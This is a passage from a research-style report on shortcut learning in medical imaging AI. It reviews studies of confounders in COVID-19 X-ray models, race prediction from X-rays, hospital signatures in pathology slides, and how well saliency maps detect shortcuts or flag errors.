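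The shoulder edit is somewhat weaker evidence. It produces an anatomically odd image, and shoulders at the top of the frame may affect a network's output more than a random piece of chest does. Still, the score moved in the direction the team had predicted.

These figures come from individual images. The p-values show that the marker was unusual among the patches of that X-ray, but they do not measure how much markers affect predictions for the average patient. The edits therefore show that the models could use markers and shoulder position, but not how much either contributed to the internal AUC. Other differences may have mattered as much. For example, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast predict the label in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays.

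### Whether to require explanation tools

DeGrave and colleagues argue that developers should have to use explanation tools, such as saliency maps and generated images, before hospitals adopt a model. Their main reason is that an external test can miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the test data. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, and found that these predictions transferred well to new hospitals. If men and women had different rates of COVID-19 in both datasets, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still benefit from it in the external test.

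Patient positioning is the team's best example of a shortcut present in both datasets. The shoulder edit indicates that a model used it, and the average images show a similar difference between positive and negative X-rays in each dataset. Half of the models' performance disappeared in the external test, and positioning could account for some of what remained, so the team concludes that only a minority came from detecting COVID-19. That is a reasonable estimate, and the argument works if shortcuts caused the entire fall, but the team did not measure how much of the external AUC came from positioning, sex or the direction of the X-ray.

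Janizek also told the Allen School that, with these tools, "problems only become clear once you look at many images." This is an argument against the common practice of printing a few convincing heatmaps as proof that a model works.

But even without explanation tools, the team had a strong reason to distrust the models, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negatives from another. That alone made the dataset unsuitable, and the drop in performance on the external test strengthened the team's doubts. The tools were useful for identifying cues, and they might have been essential if the sources had been mixed more subtly.

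It is also unclear how well the maps would catch shortcuts that external tests miss. A map might highlight soft tissue on the chest, but somebody would have to realise that this tissue could reveal the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to predict sex, but they first had to think of sex as a possible shortcut.

The researchers told Physics World that each institution should contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians should help plan the collection and look for confounders. If every hospital supplies both classes, an image's source no longer predicts its label perfectly, and developers can again calculate an AUC within each hospital. Janizek said that better data had made a large difference, while changing the network's design had made little. Developers can use explanation tools to check whether such a dataset still contains a shortcut, but a hospital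 has little reason to consider a model if its developers can't say where the images came from.

### How common these datasets were

Roberts and colleagues searched for COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans from January to October 2020. They found 2,212 papers, of which 61 were relevant and described their methods well enough for detailed review. The journal version of *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* counts 62. In both versions, they concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

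Sixteen of the 61 papers used the Kaggle X-rays of children as a control group, usually without mentioning the children's age. The share was probably much higher among X-ray models, since only 22 of the papers diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays. The reviewers did not count how many datasets took all their positives from one source and all their negatives from another, so the extent of this worst-case confounding is unknown. They judged the risk of bias from the choice of patients to be high in 45 papers, unclear in 10 and low in 6, but these judgments also cover other problems, such as unconfirmed diagnoses.

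Few of the developers could have noticed, because 47 of the 61 papers reported only internal tests. Another 13 claimed an external test, but one of these used a collection that already contained the model's training images. The reviewers call such collections "Frankenstein" datasets because people assemble them from other datasets and redistribute them under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one already included another. A developer who downloads two collections with different names may therefore have the same X-rays in both.

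It is unclear how much these models were used in patient care. According to the Allen School, at least one, COVID-Net, was in use at several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals were wary of liability.

The reviewers found these problems by reading papers and tracing where images came from, without running any of the models. They also recommend the simple test of running a model on X-rays taken before the pandemic, when nobody had COVID-19 and every positive result would be a false alarm. The images would have to come from a collection that the developers had not used for training, because a model that had learned to recognise NIH images as negative would pass easily on more NIH images.

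## Training a model to predict the suspected cue

Researchers can test whether images contain a suspected cue by training a network to predict it. Maguolo and Nanni did this for the source of the image, and Zech did it for the hospital. Researchers have also done it for the scanner and for the patient's sex and race. If such a network does better than chance on unseen images, a disease classifier trained on similar images could learn the same information.

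A stricter version starts from the disease classifier itself. Researchers remove its final layer, which turns the feature vector into a disease score. They freeze everything else and train a new final layer to predict, say, the hospital. If this works, the disease classifier *encodes* the hospital, meaning that its feature vector contains the information. It may still not *use* it. Suppose the feature vector has only two numbers, $z_1$ for cloudiness in the lungs and $z_2$ for the hospital, and the disease score is

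$$s = 1 \times z_1 + 0 \times z_2.$$

A new final layer can predict the hospital perfectly from $z_2$, but changing $z_2$ does not change the score. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and the weights are rarely exactly zero, so researchers have to measure separately how much the score depends on the hospital.

In the hip fracture study, the perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the X-ray. The evidence that the fracture model used the scanner as a cue came from the matched test set. These two results are easy to confuse. Cajas and colleagues, for example, list the study among documented shortcuts and say that the scanner predicted fractures with perfect accuracy.

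### Race in medical images

The best-known study of this kind is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Earlier work had found that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients and in women. Most radiologists believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so it was unclear how a model could treat racial groups differently. The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race.

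On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on held-out images. When the researchers tested each network on the other two collections, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98. A network for chest CT scans had an AUC of 0.96 internally and 0.87 and 0.90 on two external collections. A network for mammograms had an internal AUC of 0.81.

To find an explanation, the researchers then tried predicting race from patient records alone and retested the networks on images where a suspected explanation could not apply.

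| Suspected explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | These two facts alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays labeled "no finding" | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest pixels dimmed | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | All of these together, without the image | 0.64 to 0.65 |

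None of the recorded factors predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. Differences in equipment are also unlikely to explain the networks' performance, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine still predicted race well.

Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest. When the team trained a network on a set in which disease was equally common in each group, its AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set may have caused part of the fall. The records are also much cruder than the images. Body-mass index, for example, is a single number, while an X-ray shows where a patient carries fat and muscle. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many such features together could explain part of the result.

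*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, and these predictions held up at another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly, and the researchers concluded that their networks inferred race from known confounders. This is compatible with the X-ray study, because X-rays and heart ultrasounds show different things, but the X-ray finding may not hold for every kind of image.

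### Why the heatmaps did not help

Gichoya and colleagues also tried to find where in the X-ray the information was. They first separated coarse structure from fine detail using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves describe large shapes such as the outline of the chest, and short waves describe edges and texture. A low-pass filter blurs the image by keeping only the broad waves, while a high-pass filter keeps only the short ones. The team trained and tested new networks on images filtered to different degrees.

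With the low-pass filter, performance stayed high until the images were visibly very blurred. With the high-pass filter, it stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The networks could therefore predict race from either coarse structure or fine texture alone. Lowering the resolution to 160 by 160 pixels still left the AUC above 0.95, and networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

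The results for separate parts of the image were similar. The study's preprint, which lists its authors alphabetically, gives the details. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blacking out any one square left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing White patients from the others. They then trained networks on one square at a time:

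| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Both versions of the paper state that one square was almost as good as the whole image in most cases. That is fair for the top row but overstates the results for the other rows. Still, eight of the nine squares gave an AUC of at least 0.75, so a marker in one corner can't explain the result.

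This is why the heatmaps were of little use. Gichoya and colleagues made saliency maps for sample images and showed them to five radiologists, but no region stood out consistently. They then covered the highlighted regions and reran the original network. The AUC fell but remained at least 0.67. A heatmap can highlight a chest drain because the drain is in one place. If nearly every part of the image contains the information, there is no single object for the map to highlight, and covering the brightest region leaves plenty of information elsewhere. The team called the saliency maps "non-contributory", and the cue remains unidentified.

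In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to find disease in MIMIC-CXR images, froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients, so the network had encoded race without being trained to do so. This experiment does not appear in the published tables.

None of these experiments tested whether a disease classifier uses race. Gichoya and colleagues nonetheless write that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes" for different racial groups, which they infer by combining their own results with earlier reports of unequal performance. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a model can also do worse for one group because the labels are less accurate or the disease looks different in that group. Their recommendation that developers test models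 separately for each racial group is better supported, since this exposes unequal performance whatever the cause.

### Predicting beer from a knee

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of joint disease. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* describes how the networks predicted whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Knee X-rays should not reveal either habit. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Some press reports call these figures accuracies, which would make the networks sound better than they were.

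Knees don't show what people drink, so the networks must have inferred it from something else. A single trait that correlates with drinking beer, such as sex, could produce an AUC of this size. If half the patients were women, and 60% of women and 30% of men avoided beer, a network that recognised only the patient's sex would give high scores to 67% of those who avoid beer and low scores to 64% of those who drink it, for an AUC of 0.65. The patient's age, region and hospital could raise the AUC further.

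Hill and colleagues thought the hospital and its equipment were important. Several of them had already trained a network that identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy (Koback, Hill and colleagues, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, SPIE conference paper, 2024). Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed between centres, so a network could use the centre to predict an outcome.

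The researchers' employer, Dartmouth Health, reports that they had only marginal success when they tried to remove such cues, because the networks then found other patterns. Hill said a network could even learn the year when an X-ray was taken. If removing the known cues barely lowers performance, those cues weren't necessary, but we can't tell which of the remaining cues the network relied on. The study is best read as a warning about modest AUCs. If a network can reach 0.73 when predicting whether patients drink beer, then an AUC of 0.73 for a new disease marker in the knee is weak evidence that the marker exists.

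### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of stained tissue. Many developers train networks on scanned slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American collection to which many hospitals contributed. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether networks could recognise which hospital a slide came from, using slides from over 3,000 patients across six types of cancer.

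The average AUC for recognising the hospital was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Differences between the hospitals' patients can't account for this, because a network given the patients' clinical details instead of the slides had an average AUC of only 0.623. When Howard and colleagues applied standard methods for evening out the stain colours, the AUC stayed above 0.85 with every method and every cancer.

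They suspected staining was still the main cue, and tested this on slides from one hospital. They added an artificial staining fault to 23 slides and trained a network to pick them out from a group of 69. It identified them perfectly, and still had an AUC of at least 0.934 after colour correction. Correction evidently leaves traces of a staining difference. The real hospitals also differ in how they prepare, scan and compress their slides, so the result supports staining as a cue but doesn't rule out the others.

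The most useful part of the study is about networks that predict something medical. Researchers who use TCGA often rely on cross-validation, in which they divide the slides into, for example, three groups, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each group has served as the test set. If slides from one hospital are in all three groups, the method has the same weakness as any other internal test. Howard and colleagues compared it with "preserved-site" cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's slides in the same group. An optimisation program assigned hospitals to groups so that the proportion of each label was as similar as possible across groups.

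| What the network predicted | AUC, hospitals split across groups | AUC, hospitals kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tissue type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Survival without progression for three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

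The team could predict 56 characteristics with ordinary cross-validation. When each hospital's data was kept in a single fold, 51 of these had a lower AUC, and 20 could no longer be predicted. In breast cancer, the network seems to have predicted ancestry entirely by recognising hospitals, which serve different populations.

This comes much closer than the hospital-recognising network to showing that a model uses the cue. The large drops in performance were mostly for characteristics with no obvious appearance under the microscope, as one would expect if the predictions relied on a shortcut. Predictions of features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, barely changed. If performance had fallen mainly because slides from a new hospital look unfamiliar, which can happen in any external test, one would expect every prediction to get worse.

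Some of the individual figures are less reliable. Some mutations are rare, so a few patients can change the AUC substantially, and the colorectal slides came from too few hospitals to divide evenly. The test would also hide a real biological pattern found at only one hospital. Still, the comparison takes only extra computing time, and a developer with hospital labels can run it without knowing which feature of the slides identifies the hospital.

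The problem also affects networks that developers reuse for new tasks. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) tested two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained only on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while those from the network trained to recognise types of cancer in TCGA slides did so with over 86% accuracy.

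The first result shows that a network can encode the hospital without learning anything about medicine. The second might mean that training on cancer led the network to learn hospital signatures. It could also arise if some hospitals contributed mostly one type of cancer, because recognising the cancer would then help to identify the hospital.

Cajas and colleagues warn that a shortcut encoded in a foundation model can spread to classifiers built on it, and Kina and Petersen found shortcuts in such classifiers. Researchers still have to test whether a particular classifier uses the encoded information.

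### Varying how much a model encodes

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for whether the information a disease classifier encodes about a patient's age influences its predictions. They trained many versions of the same classifier that encode age to different degrees, then checked whether the versions that encode more age information are also less fair. If that information doesn't influence the predictions, fairness shouldn't depend on how much of it is encoded.

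Each version has shared layers that feed two final layers, one predicting disease and the other age. Training uses errors in the age predictions to correct the shared layers. The researchers multiplied these corrections by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared layers encode more information about age, and a negative number makes them discard it. The researchers trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

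To measure how strongly a network encoded age, they froze it and trained a new final layer to predict age. To measure unfairness, they calculated how the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age, and combined these into a number $s$. Over an age difference of $\Delta a$ years, performance changes by a factor of roughly

$$e^{s\,\Delta a}.$$

An $s$ of 0.01 therefore means a change of about 10.5% per decade, and an $s$ of zero means no steady change with age.

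The first experiments used NIH chest X-rays and a classifier for effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without. Among the 125 networks, those that encoded age more strongly tended to be slightly less fair (a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match). The team then removed images from the training set until the age gap was 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they instead removed images to eliminate the gap, the correlation was not significant.

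These datasets also gave the clearest evidence that encoding a cue is different from using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so checking for encoding alone would not have distinguished them. Performance changed by 47% per decade of age in networks trained on the set with the large age gap, and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced set.

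Brown and colleagues also followed up the work on race by training classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images of Black and White patients. The more strongly a network encoded race, the less fair it was (a correlation of 0.47). Some networks were fairer than the ordinary version and just as accurate, so encoding race apparently did not help detect the disease. These results provide evidence that the networks used the race information they encoded, which the earlier race study lacked, but only for one disease and one collection.

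A skin classifier was much less likely to recognise acne in older people, but changing how strongly the network encoded age did not significantly change its fairness. Brown and colleagues concluded that something other than an age shortcut probably caused the unequal performance, such as acne looking different in older skin. A shortcut had seemed plausible because the network encoded age strongly and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients.

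The correlation was 0.18 for acne (p = 0.07) and 0.22 for effusion in the original NIH data (p = 0.02). The researchers identified a shortcut for effusion but not for acne. The two correlations are nearly the same size, however, so the acne experiment is better described as inconclusive.

The method has other limits. Making a network discard age may also make it discard signs of disease that are more common in older people, so a change in fairness may not come from age alone. Brown and colleagues also define a shortcut more narrowly than this report does, counting an attribute only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. A developer can use their test to check whether a way of training produces such a shortcut, but not to measure how large the effect is in one finished network. The test also requires records of the attribute.

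### Detectives for a single cue

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from can use any difference between the hospitals' images, so its success doesn't show which cue it used. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to predict one named cue. Other researchers had found that COVID-19 models still failed on new data after developers cropped the images to the lungs, which removes the text markers. The team that trained these networks therefore suspected properties of the whole image, such as sharpness and contrast, which depend on the imaging machine and its software.

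To train a network to detect differences in sharpness, researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, divided them at random into two halves and changed the sharpness of one half. The halves were otherwise alike, so the network could tell them apart only by sharpness. The researchers trained a second network for contrast in the same way.

Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months, so the team expected no difference in sharpness or contrast. The first test checked that the detectives didn't respond to the disease itself. To pass, they had to separate positive from negative images only about as well as chance, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second test, the researchers changed the sharpness or contrast of one class, and the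 detectives separated the classes perfectly.

They then ran the detectives on other collections. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction means the cue differs between positive and negative images. They also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images.

| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Classifier trained on COVIDx | Classifier trained on Henry Ford |
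|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
| Henry Ford | – | – | – | 0.78 (internal) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Sharpness and contrast clearly predict the label in COVIDx. The team describes the last three collections as free of these shortcuts, which is slightly too strong. In BIMCV, the confidence interval for the AUC of contrast is 0.55 to 0.57, so contrast differs slightly between the classes. But a cue with an AUC of 0.56 can't help a classifier much.

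Models trained to predict a suspected cue show that the cue is associated with the disease label in a particular collection, which a hospital-recognising network does not, but they don't show that a classifier uses it. The COVIDx classifier's AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.6 on other collections, which is consistent with a shortcut, but COVIDx mixes images from sources that differ in many ways besides sharpness and contrast. The team could have tested whether the classifier relied on sharpness by changing the sharpness of the test images and checking whether its scores changed, since it already had the software.

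The detectives could also distinguish real X-rays from synthetic ones. The team compared 1,000 real MIMIC-CXR images with 943 convincing synthetic images from RoentGen, a generative model trained on the same collection. The contrast detective had an AUC of 0.05, which means it separated the two groups almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. A developer who added synthetic images to only one class of a training set could therefore create a shortcut that a person would probably not see.

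## Saliency maps on real medical datasets

Developers can use a saliency map without suspecting a particular cue, but somebody has to suspect sharpness before training a network to detect it. In principle, a developer who has never thought about hospital markers could see a bright patch over one and investigate.

### Computing a map

Grad-CAM, a common way of making these maps, works on grids of numbers inside the network. Each grid, or channel, records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. In the DenseNet-121 network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the last set of grids has 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells. The X-ray has 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The calculation has four steps:

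1. Run the X-ray through the network. Record the score $z$ for the disease and the value $A_k(u,v)$ of each channel $k$ in each cell $(u,v)$.
2. For each channel, calculate how much $z$ would change if the value in a cell rose slightly, and average this over all the cells. The result is the channel's weight, $\alpha_k$.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together and replace negative values with zero.
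4. Stretch the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

For a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L(u,v) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Bigr).$$

The method adds the channels together, so the map shows where the network found evidence but not what the evidence was. Suppose one channel detects chest drains, another detects the edge of a collapsed lung, and both have a weight of 2. A cell with a drain value of 3 and no lung edge gets 2 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 6. A cell with a lung-edge value of 3 and no drain also gets 6. The two cells look the same on the map, although one contains a shortcut and the other the disease.

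This network averages each channel before calculating the score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in such networks, if the negative values are kept, the cells of the map defined above add up to the score minus a constant, $z-b$. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the image and is not independent evidence of whether the score is right.

The simplest method that works directly with the pixels calculates the derivative $\partial z/\partial x_i$ of the score $z$ for every pixel $x_i$ and makes the pixel bright if the derivative is large. This shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, which may not be the pixels that produced it. For example, a network's score might rise with the brightness of a metal marker and level off once the marker is moderately bright. A very bright marker could then account for most of the score and still have a derivative of zero, so it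 would be dark on the map. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues applied to the COVID-19 models, reduces this problem by averaging derivatives over blends of the image with other images. But a bright patch over a marker still doesn't show whether the network responded to the marker's shape, brightness or position.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a method that traces a network's score back through particular features inside the network and illustrates each feature with example images. In one test case, a network trained on images of skin lesions had learned features with no clinical relevance. A person still has to work out what each feature's examples have in common, and a network may have hundreds of such features.

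### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced networks' learned weights with random numbers and found that some kinds of map barely changed. A network with random weights can't recognise a disease, so a map that barely changes can't be evidence of what the trained network learned. Such a map may mostly trace edges in the image, which tend to coincide with organs and so look medically sensible.

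Grad-CAM passed this check when Chapagai and colleagues tested it on their chest X-ray networks. After they randomised the final layer, the average correlation between the new maps and the originals was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for a vision transformer. Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but not that a person will interpret the map correctly.

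### Grouping thousands of maps

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, argue that nobody can inspect millions of images by hand, and that reading saliency maps one at a time is hardly better. They sort the maps first, using an extended version of spectral relevance analysis.

Their maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's score among its inputs. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it shares out the relevance $R_k$ of unit $k$ among the units $j$ that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

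$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k.$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $k$. The shares always add up to the same total, and at the last step they land on the pixels. (In practice, Anders and colleagues adjust the rule from layer to layer, for instance to favour positive contributions.)

The researchers sort the maps for a class of images by comparing them in pairs and linking each map to the ones it most resembles. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then groups the maps using these links. If a network recognises most horses by their shape but some by a photographer's watermark, the maps for the watermarked images should form a separate group. The researchers also score how cleanly the groups separate, so that people can first check the classes most likely to contain something odd.

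On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, this led them to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and to mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl. They checked the score by inspecting 103 classes by hand. A high score was a good indicator that a class contained a suspicious cue, but some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one too.

Anders and colleagues conclude that a person must still decide which groups reflect a shortcut, because the sorting only ranks them by how distinctive they are. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinctive groups contained good examples of swimming trunks. The suspicious group, in which every picture showed a man's bare upper body, came third out of 32.

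### The coloured patches

Anders and colleagues also analysed the ISIC 2019 skin images, and they include coloured plasters in a list of artifacts described as "known (and in this paper discovered)". They don't separate the two kinds, so it is unclear whether saliency maps revealed the plasters. If they did, this could be the best medical example of saliency maps discovering a shortcut.

The plasters were already known when Anders and colleagues listed them in a text from December 2020. Bissoto and colleagues had labeled patches on the skin by hand in a smaller set of ISIC images in 2019. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020, describes colourful patches in about half of the benign images in a set of 21,654, and in none of the cancerous ones. It is unclear who first noticed the patches, but they were common enough to spot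 by looking through the benign images.

Rieger and colleagues didn't use saliency maps to find the patches in their images either. They divided each photograph into areas of similar colour and picked out the areas that differed strongly from typical white skin. They then trained a network with a penalty for giving importance to those areas, and compared it with two ordinary networks. These are averages over three training runs:

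| Training | AUC, all test images | AUC, test images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Images with patches left out | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| All images, with the penalty | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A model that recognised only the patches would have an AUC of about 0.75 on the full set, so learning the cue would help. In the first row, the network does worse when the cue is absent, as in the chest drain result. But the second row shows almost the same drop for a network that saw no patches in training and so could not have learned that they mean benign. Most of the drop must have another cause. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests one: the benign images with patches are consistently at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

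The penalty raised the AUC on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89, which suggests that the ordinary network relied on the patches to some extent. Rieger and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps, which assign less importance to the patches for the penalised network than for the ordinary one. These maps illustrate a cue the team had already located with a colour rule. A stronger test would be to add a patch to photographs of cancers and measure how far the scores fall.

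### Text in a reused network

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) make a better case for saliency maps in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They examined PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained on radiology images and their captions, without disease labels. Developers can put a small classifier on top of it when they have few images of their own.

The team did this for COVID-19, imitating the early months of the pandemic. They combined 2,597 negative X-rays from the NIH with 342 positive and 193 negative images from Cohen's public repository. The test set had 70 positive images, 45 negative ones from the NIH and 25 negative ones from the repository. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%.

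Because the repository supplied both classes, the researchers could also calculate accuracy on its images alone, which was 75.2%. The classifier got every NIH image right but misclassified 10 of the repository's 25 negative images (40%) as positive. With so few images, the true false-positive rate could be considerably higher or lower, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sources.

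The team then asked why PubMedCLIP treats two X-rays as similar. It represents each image as a feature vector, $\Phi(x)$, and measures similarity by multiplying the vectors together:

$$y = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle.$$

A method called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image, much as layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score among pixels. For two example pairs of COVID-19 images, most of the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays.

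This explains the false alarms well. If the network represents images with printed text similarly, the classifier will have trouble separating sick from healthy patients in a repository where many images contain text. It also fits PubMedCLIP's training, which rewarded matching images with captions, a task that text inside an image often helps with.

The paper reports the difference between the two sources before it presents the maps, so the maps can't be credited with raising the suspicion. Text was already a known cue, since DeGrave and colleagues had found that annotations distinguished images from the same repository. Still, Kauffmann and colleagues emphasise that their maps needed neither disease labels nor records of where the images came from. A developer without those records would see only the 88.6%, but could find the text by looking at the maps.

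The maps also explain PubMedCLIP rather than the COVID-19 classifier, so we can only infer that the classifier relied on the text. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the same inference more directly on everyday photographs. Their maps showed that CLIP, the general model on which PubMedCLIP is based, used a logo to match pictures of garbage trucks, while two other networks used the truck. When the team added the logo to every test picture of a truck, the accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, as the maps had indicated, while the accuracies of the other two changed by 0.3 points or less. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought the accuracy on pictures with the logo back to 85.0%, which confirmed the cause.

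### Catching errors at a new hospital

Many developers show a heatmap beside each result, hoping that a doctor will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to do this. They trained their two networks on NIH images and tested them on other NIH images and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

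The first test was whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. For 520 findings at Stanford, it did 57.5% of the time with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The results varied widely by finding. DenseNet-121's brightest point fell inside the outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but for only 5.3% of thickened lung linings in Hanoi.

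If a saliency map misses the abnormality, that doesn't prove the network used a shortcut. The map's cells are 32 pixels wide, which may be too coarse to pick out a thin lining. An enlarged heart is easier to locate because it is big and always in the same place.

The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the map's brightness that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. An evenly spread map scores 1, while a map that puts 80% of its brightness on a chest filling half the image scores 1.6.

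If the network gave wrong answers because it relied on the wrong part of the image, those answers should have lower values than correct ones. For DenseNet-121, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong answers. The next table covers the findings that this network reported as present. The first two columns give the AUC for separating correct reports from false alarms. The last column gives the change in that AUC when the researchers added the map's concentration to a detector that already used two measures of the network's confidence.

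| Site | Map's concentration on the chest | Score's distance from the threshold | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The largest gain for the vision transformer was 0.005, and no confidence interval for either network at any site extended above 0.011. The networks' confidence did not predict errors very well, but adding the saliency map made almost no improvement.

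In Hanoi, the saliency maps were informative but still made the detector worse. The researchers had calibrated the detector on NIH images, where predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi, predictions with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the detector adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction. Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital, since within a single finding the maps were close to useless at both.

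Maps did help in one setting, when the researchers recalibrated the detector with labeled images from Stanford. Adding the map then improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. A hospital with its own labeled images can also use them to adjust the threshold, which Chapagai and colleagues consider a better use.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a heatmap to judge an individual prediction, but much weaker evidence about whether heatmaps can reveal shortcuts, which is a different task. If a network relied on a corner marker in every X-ray, its heatmaps would be bright in the corner whether its answer was right or wrong. They couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, but anyone who looked at fifty of them would notice the marker.

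The measure would also miss some of the best-known shortcuts. A chest drain is inside the chest, so if a network detected only drains, its saliency maps would still be well concentrated and look sensible.

### The argument over explanations

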